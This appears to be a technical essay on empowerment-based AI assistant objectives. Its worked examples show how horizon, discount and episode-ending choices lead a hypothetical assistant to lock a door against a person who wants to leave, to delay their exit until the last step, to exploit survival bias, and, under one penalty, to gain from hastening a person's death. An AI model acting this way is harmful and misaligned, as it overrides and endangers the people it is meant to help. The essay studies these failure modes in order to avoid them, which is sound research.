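| *T* | Switches, trajectories | Absorbing goals, trajectories | Goals that can be left, trajectories | Switches, final states | Goals, final states |
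|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 3 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6.97 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 30 bits | 5.36 bits | 23.22 bits | 7 bits | 2.32 bits |

At *T* = 10, the useless switches lead by 24.64 bits, compared with 5.30 at *T* = 3. Of the 24.64 bits, 17.86 come from the goals being absorbing and 6.78 from there being more switches than goals. Absorption's share of the lead rises from 62% at *T* = 3 to 72% at *T* = 10.

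When the score counts final states, lengthening the window strengthens the assistant's preference for the switches only up to a point. Seven switches have only 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, so their score stops rising at 7 bits once the person has time to flip them all. The assistant still prefers the switches after that, but their lead over the goals stays at 4.68 bits however long the window is.

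Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches score higher than the goals at every window length if there is at least one more switch than there are goals. With long windows, far fewer switches are enough. A single light switch, for example, gives the person two choices at each step, so it is worth *T* bits. At *T* = 4, four absorbing goals score slightly higher, with 4.09 bits against the switch's 4. At *T* = 5 the switch scores 5 bits and the goals 4.39, so an assistant that maximises this score would give the person the light switch and block all four goals.

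That reversal depends on the goals being absorbing. If the person could leave them, they would have five choices per step, compared with two with the switch, and the goals would offer more trajectories at every horizon. The reversal also depends on counting trajectories rather than final states. Counting final states gives 1 bit for the switch's two settings and 2.32 bits for the four goals plus the starting point, whatever the horizon.

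All these comparisons score the person only at the starting point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an assistant in use would add up scores over the states its policy leads to, which can change the result. Here it would make the result worse, because a person who enters a goal on the first step scores zero from then on, while a person in front of the switches keeps the full score at every step.

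#### Paths with no fixed horizon

A designer might hope to avoid choosing a window at all. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a measure that covers the whole future and gives later steps less weight through a discount factor. It rewards an agent for varied paths of actions and states. In its simplest form, for a deterministic world, the value of a state in bits is

$$V(s) = \log_2 \sum_{a} 2^{\gamma V(s')},$$

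where the sum runs over the available actions and *s′* is the state each one leads to. They intended it as a theory of an agent's own behaviour, but an assistant could use it to score a person. An absorbing state with one action has a value of zero, as under empowerment.

If the person in the shut room has seven available actions and γ = 0.9, the formula gives log₂ 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 28.07 bits. Opening the door adds an eighth action, leaving, after which the person has no further choices. This raises the value by less than a ten-millionth of a bit, even while the person is still in the room, because the formula counts each action according to the variety that follows it.

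If pushing the locked door counts as an action, the person now has eight actions in the shut room, all of which leave them inside. The path measure counts actions whether or not they have different effects, so the value rises to 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 bits, compared with 28.07 when the door is open. An assistant that used this measure would lock the door even if it judged the person only by the state they were in at the start. Empowerment counts pushing a locked door and standing still only once, because both lead to the same state.

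### How far ahead is far enough

A longer horizon stopped the blocking in the Dead End grid experiments but strengthened the case for it in the result about the switches. The effect depends on whether the person can leave the goal. A longer horizon removes the reason for blocking if the person can get back from the goal to about as many states as they would have had otherwise, and if *n* covers the journey. If they can't get back, a longer horizon adds no options at the goal but may add many in the states outside it.

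If the corridor is short, the return journey has to fit inside the horizon with at least one step to spare. In the walled corridor, three steps bring the person back just inside the room, but the goal still scores only 2 bits, against 2.81 for the locked room. A fourth step lets them reach any of the other six places, which raises the goal's score above the locked room's. For a corridor of *k* cells off the same room, the goal outscores the locked room from *n* = *k* + 1, as long as *k* is no more than six. In a longer corridor, *n* = 7 is enough, because the corridor's own cells count as reachable states too. If a designer chooses *n* = 4 after testing an assistant on three-cell corridors, the goal in a five-cell corridor scores only 2.32 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the level objective then gives 27.61 for the open door and 28.07 for the shut one, so the assistant blocks again.

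Many goals, such as the posted letter, lie between these two cases because the person can walk away from them but can't undo them. At *n* = 1, a person at the letterbox can end in any of the seven places with the letter unposted, or post it and stay where they are. That makes 8 outcomes, or 3 bits, compared with 2.81 bits once they have posted it, so posting reduces their options by 0.19 bits. At *n* = 2 and every longer horizon, they have time to post the letter and still walk anywhere in the room, so posting reduces their options by a full bit.

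So lengthening the horizon from one step to two makes an assistant more reluctant to let the person post the letter, even though they can walk away from the letterbox freely. The one-step count left out most of what the person could do after posting, so it undervalued the choice they were about to use up. A designer who lengthens *n* to stop an assistant from blocking corridors can therefore give it a stronger reason to cover the letterbox.

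## Discounting: how patience can make the assistant block the finish

The look-ahead horizon determines the score of a single state. To choose between leaving the door open and holding it shut, the assistant must also compare scores at different times, and its discount factor determines how much the later ones count. An assistant with a discount factor close to 1 is patient, so it counts the person's options ten steps from now almost as much as their options today. If the person would have finished by then and would score zero, a patient assistant has a reason to stop them from finishing.

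### Two discounts, often with one symbol

The assistant's discount factor, γ, applies to whole scores, while the discount inside the measure, which we can call δ, affects the score of a single state. Like the horizon *n*, δ sets how far ahead the influence of a present action counts, but with δ the weight of that influence fades gradually instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps.

Heitzig and Potham use separate symbols for two discounts. One reduces the value of goals that take the person longer to reach, and the other reduces the weight of later moments in the robot's objective. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, also separate the two and point out that they are not equivalent. But *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses γ for both, and so do Ji and colleagues.

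Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They describe their objective as the earlier one with γ = 0, but γ can refer to both the assistant's discount factor and the discount inside the measure. If they mean only the assistant's discount factor, only the present step counts, which fits their formula. If they also mean the discount inside the measure, the score would cover only about the next word, but their formula refers to future text in general.

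### The blocking threshold

Suppose the assistant uses the level objective and the exit is absorbing. The person scores *a* in the room with the door open and *b* with the door shut. While the door is open, they leave with probability *p* at each step.

Let *V* be the total discounted score the assistant can expect if it leaves the door open. The person scores *a* now. With probability 1 − *p* they are still in the room at the next step, and the assistant can again expect *V* from there, discounted once. With probability *p* they have left, and every later score is zero. Therefore

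$$V = a + \gamma(1-p)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\text{open}} = \frac{a}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With the door shut, the person scores *b* at every step, which adds up to

$$V_{\text{shut}} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The shut door has the higher total when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{a-b}{bp}.$$

The left side is γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, the combined weight of all future steps when the present step has weight 1. On the right, *a* − *b* is the amount an open door adds to the person's score now, and *bp* is the amount it puts at risk at each later step. The assistant can't do better by opening the door for a while and shutting it later, because the comparison is the same at every step while the person is still in the room.

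The next table uses the room's scores, *a* = 3 and *b* = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, and gives the two totals at γ = 0.9 as an example.

| Chance of leaving per step, *p* | Average steps until they leave | The assistant blocks if γ is above | Open door at γ = 0.9 | Shut door at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 28.07 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.41 | 15.79 | 28.07 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.87 | 27.52 | 28.07 |
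| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 29.73 | 28.07 |

The more determined the person is to leave, the lower the discount factor at which the assistant blocks them. At γ = 0.9, it leaves the exit open only for someone who would stay for more than about 131 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, that threshold rises to about 1,443 steps.

Knowing the person better makes this problem worse. If the assistant expects the person to choose among their eight actions at random, it sets *p* at 1/8, and the threshold is 0.35. If it then learns that the person always heads for the exit, *p* rises to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.06. An assistant with a discount factor of 0.2 would therefore open the door when it expected random actions, but shut it after learning that the person wanted to leave.

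The threshold is also lower when the room has more places to stand. With two places, the assistant blocks a determined person when γ is above 0.37. With 100 places, the threshold is 0.002, because opening the door adds little to a hundred options and leaving gives up a great deal. With only one place, the shut room scores zero, so the assistant opens the door at any discount factor above zero.

A designer could try to avoid this by setting γ very low, but an assistant that ignores the future is often little help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares an assistant with γ = 0.9 to a greedy one with γ = 0, which always took the action that empowered the person most at that moment. The greedy assistant did far worse. This is unsurprising because the assistant moves blocks around a grid by pushing them one cell at a time, and clearing a path can take several moves before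 the person gains any options.

### When patience helps

A higher γ can only strengthen the case for blocking an absorbing exit, because the loss of options there is permanent. In a dead end, the loss may be temporary. For example, if the three-cell corridor with a wall at the end is a storeroom, the person might walk to the last cell, pick something up, walk back and then stay in the room.

With *n* = 1, the person scores 3 bits in the room before setting off, then 1.58, 1.58, 1, 1.58 and 1.58 bits on the trip, and 3 bits at every step afterwards. With the door shut, they score 2.81 bits at every step. Before discounting, the person scores about 6.7 bits less over the whole trip than they would by staying locked in, but the open door adds 0.19 bits for every step they spend in the room.

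With a discount factor of 0.9, the open door is worth 24.36 and the shut door 28.07, so the assistant blocks the trip. At 0.99, the totals are 292.57 and 280.74, and the assistant lets the person go. The assistant switches at about 0.97, where the small gains after the trip carry enough weight to make up for the trip itself. It also opens the door below about 0.14, because it then gives the trip almost no weight.

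With a long horizon, as in the successful Dead End runs, the assistant has no loss to wait out. Patience helps at a short horizon only if the person comes back. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the comparison depends only on the person's long-run average score.

### The discount inside the measure

In a measure with a discount δ, the score is the information that the person's choice carries about their state after a random delay. At each step, starting with the present one, the delay ends with probability 1 − δ, so it lasts *k* steps with probability (1 − δ)δᵏ. With δ = 0.9, it averages nine steps.

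Ji and colleagues calculate that a person one step away from *K* absorbing states, any of which they can enter, can score at most δ log₂ *K* bits. The person's choice can be fully determined from their state unless the clock stops before they have moved, which happens with probability 1 − δ. With four absorbing goals, this maximum is 1 bit at δ = 0.5, 1.8 bits at δ = 0.9 and 1.98 bits at δ = 0.99. The score is zero once the person has entered a goal, whatever δ is, so raising δ makes the drop at the finish larger, just as a longer horizon does.

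Schneider and colleagues apply a discount in another way. They used empowerment to give a robot's policy a useful starting point before it learned a particular task, and they found that long horizons made almost all states score the same. In their grid, this had happened by *n* = 32. So they added up the empowerment at every horizon and gave longer horizons less weight:

$$E_\delta(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \delta^k\,E_{k+1}(s)$$

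Here *H* is the length of the episode. The results depended on *n* when the researchers used a single horizon but hardly at all on δ when they used this sum, so they kept δ at 0.95.

They did not design this measure for assistants, but we can apply it to both kinds of goal. In the room with an absorbing exit, the person's score at every horizon is 3 bits with the door open and 2.81 bits with it shut. The weighted sum multiplies both scores by the same number. That number cancels out of the blocking threshold, so the assistant blocks at the same values of γ as before.

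The measure does help when the goal is at the closed end of the three-cell corridor and the person can leave it. Over a long episode with δ = 0.95, the goal's weighted average is 3.06 bits, compared with 2.81 for the locked room, so the assistant has no reason to block the person, even if they stay at the goal. With δ = 0.8, the goal averages only 2.41 bits, so a patient assistant would again block them.

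### Effective empowerment

The scores so far depend on the best use the person could make of their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead uses effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. An assistant can estimate it from observed behaviour, without searching for the policy that would give the person the most influence. The score of a state is

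$$I(A;S_+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(S_+\mid s,A)}{P(S_+\mid s)}\right],$$

where *A* is the person's present action and $S_+$ is their state after the random delay. The average runs over the actions the person tends to choose and the states that follow, given how the assistant behaves. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these scores.

Since only the present action counts, the score depends on whether the person sticks to their choices. Suppose two people are in the room with the door shut, and each picks one of the seven places at random. One picks again at every step, while the other goes to the first place they picked and stays there.

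| Discount inside the measure, δ | Picks a new place at every step | Picks once and stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 bits | 1.24 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.03 bits | 2.37 bits |
| 0.99 | less than 0.001 bits | 2.74 bits |

A higher δ lowers the restless person's score, because their later moves wipe out the effect of the present one. It raises the other person's score, but only for that first choice. After that they stay put, and every step scores zero.

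### A person who knows what they want scores zero

The zero follows from another way of writing the same quantity:

$$I(A;S_+\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S_+,s)\le H(A\mid s)$$

A person's effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will do. If they always take the same action in a given state, there is no uncertainty and their effective empowerment is zero, so someone who walks straight to their goal scores the same as someone who cannot move. This holds for any δ and in any world, however much the person's action changes that world.

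For the assistant at the exit door, this removes even the small advantage of an open door. Suppose it scores one step ahead, and the person always leaves if they can but wanders at random among the seven places if they can't. The person's score is then zero with the door open, both in the room and after they leave, and 2.81 bits at every step with the door shut. Because the shut door scores higher from the first step, the assistant blocks them at every discount factor, even zero.

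If the person leaves with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the seven places at random, the open room scores

$$a = h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 7,$$

where *h*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether they will leave. The next table gives the resulting thresholds and those for ordinary empowerment.

| *p* | Open room, effective empowerment | Blocks if γ is above, effective | Blocks if γ is above, ordinary |
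|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.86 bits | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 bits | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 bits | blocks at any γ | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 bits | blocks at any γ | 0.06 |

Once *p* is above about 0.32, the open room scores less than the shut one, so no discount factor is low enough. If the person rarely uses the exit, it adds only 0.05 bits instead of 0.19. Jung and colleagues described a similar effect when they compared empowerment with the mutual information an agent gets by choosing its actions at random. If 99 of its 100 actions have the same effect and the other has a different one, random choice gives only about 0.08 bits, while empowerment gives one bit for the two distinct outcomes.

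These results depend on what the person does after the door is shut. If they keep trying the handle, their behaviour is as predictable as before, so they score zero either way and the assistant has no preference between shutting the door and leaving it open. The assistant gains by shutting the door only if the person gives up and does something less predictable.

The results also depend on whether the assistant already knows the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person who pursues a known goal without randomness generates no information through their actions. If the goal is unknown, the same behaviour can generate information equal to the uncertainty about the goal, which is 2 bits for four equally likely goals. An assistant that has watched people with many different goals may therefore give a determined newcomer a positive score at first, but the score drops to zero once their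 first moves have revealed the goal.

Ellis and colleagues use the low score of predictable actions to decide what the assistant should type. When a programmer types boilerplate, the routine code that almost any program needs, their next words are easy to guess, so their effective empowerment is low. The assistant therefore offers to type the predictable part and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Ellis and colleagues trained it on the longest continuation of each program to which a language model still assigned a high enough probability.

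In a double-blind study of 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's.

The study doesn't test whether such an assistant would stop someone from finishing, because the programmer could stop at any time and the objective covered only the present step. If the objective had covered later steps too, a finished program would have scored zero, because the programmer would have typed nothing more. The assistant could then have gained by suggesting code that left the programmer with more decisions to make.

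### What the reward theorem guarantees

The main theoretical argument for effective empowerment is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links it to how well the person does. The theorem assumes that the person usually prefers better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(κ*Q*), where *Q* is the total discounted reward the person can expect after that action, and a higher κ means fewer mistakes. For discount factors close enough to 1,

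$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\kappa}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where *J* is the person's average total reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of their effective empowerment, and *e* is about 2.72. Both discounts approach 1 together, because the paper uses one symbol for them. More effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum reward. For the same amount of it, though, the guaranteed minimum halves when κ doubles, so the promise is weakest for people who make few mistakes.

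The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so no state is a more likely goal than any other, and that the person can reach every state.

#### An average over goals

*J* averages over all the rewards the person might have had, so it can be high even if the assistant makes one particular goal impossible. Suppose the person in the room wants to be in exactly one of eight states, the seven places or the far side of the exit, and each is equally likely. If the assistant holds the door shut, the person can still reach their goal in seven cases out of eight, an average of 87.5%. But the person in our example wants to leave, so their chance is zero, even though the assistant would meet a guarantee that the average is at least 80%.

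Real goals are also unevenly spread. More people want to leave a room through its exit than want to stand in one particular spot. According to the proof's appendix, most other distributions of rewards would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, the designer would need to know something about people's goals, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

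Ji and colleagues show that, under an uneven distribution, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless for the rewards people actually have, because their influence is over things they don't care about.

Even with evenly spread rewards, a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't mean a higher average reward. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, one starting point gives the agent reliable access to two states. A second lets it aim for any of three, but it sometimes lands in the wrong state. The first starting point gives more empowerment but a lower average reward, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the one that was worse for the person.

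#### Whether the theorem covers absorbing goals

The assumption that the person can reach every state, as formally worded, allows absorbing goals. It requires only that, for some behaviour of the person and the assistant, a person who begins at the starting state has some chance of being in any given state after the random delay. The room with an absorbing exit meets this condition because, if the door is open and the person wanders at random, they could be in any of the seven places or beyond the exit when the delay ends.

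One step of the proof also relies on the claim that, once a person's way of behaving is fixed, their distant future doesn't depend on where they are now or what they do next. This is false when there are two absorbing exits, because someone who has gone through the left one can never get beyond the right one. Their choice of exit determines their whole future, so the proof fails.

With a single absorbing exit and an open door, the step holds but the guarantee is trivial. Anyone who has some chance of leaving at each time step will eventually leave, whatever they do now. Their effective empowerment therefore shrinks to zero as the discount approaches 1, and the theorem guarantees only that their average reward is at least zero. So it guarantees nothing useful about absorbing goals in either case.

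Ji and colleagues prove a related bound that doesn't require the person to reach every state, and test it in small worlds where every action leads to an absorbing state. The bound covers how well someone can do from a given starting state by choosing among behaviours they have already learned. It supports opening the door for a person who is still in the room, but gives no guarantee for someone who has already left, because their empowerment is zero.

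The appendix to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions that a world always meets the condition about reaching every state if it occasionally resets and puts the person in a new state, which could be any state. Someone who has left through the exit will eventually be back in the room, so the finish is not absorbing.

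## Episodic and continuing formulations: what the model says happens after the finish

So far, the exit has mostly led to a single state that the person never leaves. If the model instead returns them to the room a moment later, the assistant may open the door it would otherwise hold shut, even though the room and the measure are the same. The designer has to decide what happens after the finish, and reinforcement learning has several standard ways to specify this.

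### Ways to code an ending

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, distinguishes three kinds of task. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, a continuing task never ends, and a finite-horizon problem lasts for a fixed number of steps.

For the assistant at the exit door, an episode that stops at the finish is no better than an absorbing state that scores zero forever. Without discounting, and if the person leaves at the first opportunity, the assistant earns 3 bits in total with the door open, however long the episode might have lasted. With the door shut, it earns 2.81 bits at every step. The open door therefore gives the higher total only if the episode has one step. Over two steps, the shut door gives 5.61 bits to the open door's 3, and the gap grows with each further step.

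A model can even send the person back to the start without changing this. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives the example of a chain of three states in which the agent loses one point per step until it walks off the right-hand end. The designer can put an absorbing state there, or make the last step lead back to the first state, with a discount factor of 0 for that step alone. The total is the same either way, because rewards from the new run don't count towards the old one. The assistant benefits from the person's return only if rewards after the finish still count towards its score.

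A time limit can instead lead the assistant to delay the person's exit. Pardo and colleagues describe a "Last Moment" problem, in which an agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap that gives a reward of 1 on entry and −1 at every later step. An agent that can track the time left waits until the last step, then jumps. An assistant with a ten-step limit can do the same with the door. It holds the door shut for nine steps and opens it for the tenth, so the person gets out only when their leaving can no longer lower the score. This earns 28.27 bits, compared with 28.07 for holding the door shut throughout.

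This happens only if the limit is part of the task. If the limit only divides training into short runs, and the designer adds the value of continuing past it, as in the hopping-robot experiment, a patient assistant keeps an absorbing exit shut on the tenth step too.

### The sign of the score

A score of zero after the finish isn't neutral if the steps before it score above or below zero. If they score above zero, the agent does better by prolonging the episode, because finishing ends its gains. If they score below zero, the agent does better by hurrying, because finishing ends its losses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

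*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports both in programs that learn by copying an expert. A second program, the discriminator, judges how closely each action resembles the expert's, and a formula turns that judgement into a reward. One common formula gives only positive rewards. In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The program earns about 0.30 for copying the first step and 0.48 for the second. Going back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing, but the program can then collect the 0.30 again. With a discount factor of 0.99, one detour raises the total from 0.77 to 1.06, and more detours raise it further.

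The same problem appeared with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the program failed completely to copy the expert, even with 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly once the discriminator could assign that state a reward. In a hopping task, where a fall ends the episode, the bias helped. The program reached about a third of the expert's score with an untrained discriminator that gave the same positive reward at every step.

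*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds the effect in an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. But in this model death always counts as zero, so shifting the other rewards from positive to negative makes an agent that avoided death seek it.

Empowerment never falls below zero, so the level objective has a survival bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes two small worlds that differ only in their reward, which is +1 per step in the first and −1 per step in the second. The agent can end the episode early in both, so the best policy is to carry on in the first and stop at once in the second. An assistant that adds up a person's empowerment is in the same position as the agent in the first world, because every step adds to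 its total unless the person has no options at all.

#### Changing the sign

A designer could remove the bias by subtracting a fixed penalty *c* from the person's empowerment at every step until the episode ends. In the room with γ = 0.9, leaving at once is then worth 3 − *c*, and staying behind the shut door is worth (2.81 − *c*)/0.1. The assistant opens the door if *c* is above 2.79. The penalty must stop when the episode ends, because one that continued forever would lower both totals equally.

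Kostrikov and colleagues' solution, which rewards the absorbing state itself, requires the same number. A person who has left would have to score more than 2.79 bits at every later step, nearly as much as a person locked in the room scores.

Both changes apply to any ending, good or bad. With *c* = 3, a person in a narrow tunnel scores 1.58 − 3 = −1.42 at each step, or about −14.15 in total if they stay there. The person's death would stop those losses, so the assistant would have a reason to hasten it. The discriminator learns its reward from demonstrations, but it gives every absorbing state the same description, a marker for "absorbing" and zeros for everything else. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this can hinder learning when only some of a task's possible endings are successes.

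Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a version of their path measure that is neutral in sign. It compares the agent's behaviour with a random choice among the available actions, which in effect subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions. Without any other reward, the best possible score is then zero in every state, however many options the person has. An assistant that used this version would have no reason to block or open the exit.

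### When the person comes back

Suppose a person who leaves spends one step outside, where they have no choices, and then returns to a fixed place in the room, ready to leave again. This task never ends, so we can compare average scores per step, which *Reinforcement Learning* gives as the usual replacement for the sum in continuing tasks.

At *n* = 1, the person scores 3 bits in the room and zero outside, because their only next step from outside is back into the room. If they leave whenever they can, they average 1.5 bits, compared with 2.81 if the door stays shut, so a patient assistant still blocks them. At *n* = 2, the first step from outside takes them back into the room and the second gives them their usual eight outcomes. They score 3 bits both inside and outside, so their average is 3 and the assistant opens the door.

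The next table extends this to longer pauses. Each step of a pause is a separate state in the model, because the state has to include how long the person has been away.

| Steps outside | Average at *n* = 1 | Average at *n* = 2 | Average at *n* = 3 | Average at *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 2.06 bits | 3.11 bits | 3.17 bits |
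| 3 | 0.75 bits | 1.54 bits | 2.37 bits | 3.20 bits |
| Door held shut | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

In each row, the open door scores higher once the horizon is one step longer than the pause. For pauses of six steps or more, a horizon no longer than the pause is enough, but only because the count treats different moments of the wait as different outcomes. Either way, the horizon has to grow with the pause. If a step lasts one second and the next task begins after a night's sleep, the assistant must look thousands of steps ahead.

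Lengthening the horizon is a more effective way to get the assistant to open the door than making it less patient. With a one-step pause and *n* = 1, the assistant opens the door only if its discount factor is below 0.069, slightly above the threshold of 0.064 for an absorbing exit. At *n* = 2, it opens the door at any discount factor, because the person scores more at every step.

#### Counting later tasks at a reduced weight

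White suggests a compromise called soft termination, in which points after the finish still count, but much less. In White's example, a taxi loses points for every move and extra points for turning, particularly with a passenger on board. When the score stopped at the pick-up, the taxi took a good route to the passenger but arrived facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip, and it lost 8 points over the whole journey. With a discount factor of 0.1 at the pick-up, it planned for some of the later turns and lost 7.7 points.

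White also tried a version with a small mistake in how the ending was coded, which did far more damage. It applied a discount factor of 0 whenever the taxi was at the pick-up point with a passenger on board, instead of only to the pick-up itself. Each return to that point then cut off all later penalties, so the taxi stayed nearby and never delivered anyone.

Soft termination does little to help the person in the room. With a one-step pause, *n* = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 everywhere else, the assistant opens the door only if the discount factor on the step through the exit is above 0.89, which means the person's later life has to count almost in full.

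### Goals that reappear

Designers can also keep a task going by moving the goal. In a simulation by Pardo and colleagues, a ball pushes a cube to a target, and the target jumps to a new random position as soon as the cube touches it. The program trained in runs of 50 steps, but the task has no end.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device in Disempower-Grid, a collection of small worlds for testing whether an assistant that helps one person harms another. A user, a bystander and the assistant share a grid with walls and movable boxes. When the user reaches their goal, they receive a reward of 1 and the goal reappears in another open cell. Episodes last 50 steps, the assistant's discount factor is 0.99, and the look-ahead horizon is 3.

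When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander had less empowerment than under an assistant that acts at random in 27% to 56% of 400 random layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant inferred the user's goal instead, the bystander lost empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts.

These percentages describe harm to the bystander, and the design says little about whether an assistant would block the user's own finish. A goal that reappears is never absorbing, so the main reason for blocking is missing. The goal doesn't enter the user's score either. To estimate empowerment, the program tries each possible first move, lets everyone move at random for the other two steps, and records only where the user ends up. (This also means that a determined user doesn't score zero, as they would if the estimate used their real behaviour.)

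The design can show whether an assistant gets in the way for other reasons. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. A goal reappears only after someone has reached it, so the bystander never got a new one and kept trying to reach the old one.

Disempower-Grid also has a setting that stops goals from reappearing. Yang and colleagues report results for one layout with this setting, in which people had to fetch a key before entering the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment earned the user more reward than one that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, and both did better than a random assistant. So the assistant did not stop the user from finishing. But if the user can still leave the goal after reaching it, maximising empowerment gives the assistant no reason to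 keep them from reaching it. A direct test would make the reached goal absorbing in some runs and let it reappear in others, then count how often the user reaches the goal.

### Handing back at the next decision

In writing, finishing one small part usually leads to another choice. A programmer who completes a line has to decide what the next one should do. Empower, the coding assistant from Ellis and colleagues, relies on this when it stops at the programmer's next real decision.

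To find where the predictable text ends, they cut each program at a random point and multiplied together a language model's probabilities for the tokens (words or parts of words) that followed, until the product fell below a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the running products are 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036. With a threshold of 1/16, the value in the user study, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. With a threshold of 0.8, roughly the value in the simulations, it learns to write only the first.

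In this model, finishing leads to a terminal state, but only the programmer can finish. The assistant learns by copying stretches of existing programs rather than by collecting a score over time, so it gains nothing by prolonging the work.

Each of the study's 18 programmers worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, with the order of the assistants randomized. The untrained model could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

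| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per programmer | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24), but the 78% preference for Empower is less likely to be (*p* = 0.015). Programmers accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21, because it made far fewer. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may be why people deleted less. The study is fairly good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops early, but it didn't measure whether they finished their tasks more often.

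In simulations, Ellis and colleagues had a language model play the programmer on 554 competition problems, with up to 50 rounds of suggestions and replies for each. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability. In this setting, raising the programmer's influence over the next choice helped them finish.

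### Scoring the finish by the tasks that could follow

A designer who doesn't know what the next task will be can average over many possible ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, do this for an agent with a task of its own. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks a vase on the way to its goal, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore receives an extra reward in each state *s*:

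$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal *i*, and β sets the weight of future tasks relative to the present one. $V_i(s)$ is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach goal *i* from *s*, so it is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. *D*(*s*) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ in every other state.

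This choice of *D* removes the bias towards prolonging the episode. An agent that stayed in one state forever would collect that state's value at weight 1 − γ at every step, and

$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=1.$$

A terminal state gives the agent the same total reward all at once, so stopping does not in itself leave the agent worse off. It loses reward only if it stops in a state with worse prospects.

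We can apply this score to the person in the room, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and eight equally likely goals (the seven places and the far side of the exit). Behind a shut door, the person is already at one goal and can reach six others in one step, so their state scores (1 + 6 × 0.9)/8 = 0.80. With the door open, it scores 0.91. If the exit is absorbing, a person beyond it has reached one goal and can never reach the other seven, so their state scores 0.125.

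Leaving at once is then worth 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.20, compared with 0.80 for staying locked in, so the assistant still blocks the exit. If the person can return to a fixed place in the room in one step and to any other place there in two, the value of the state beyond the exit rises to 0.845. Leaving at once is then worth 0.85, so the assistant opens the door. Under this method, later tasks add to the value of finishing the current one only if the model includes a way to carry them out.

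#### Other people's tasks

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to what other people could do after the agent has finished. In one experiment, an agent collects a package from a locked room and then has to leave the only key somewhere. It loses one point per step, and when it finishes it gets credit for how many of five other agents could reach the key. When this credit had a low weight, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At five times that weight, it took the key to a room that four could enter, and at 25 times the low weight, it took the key to a common area open to all.

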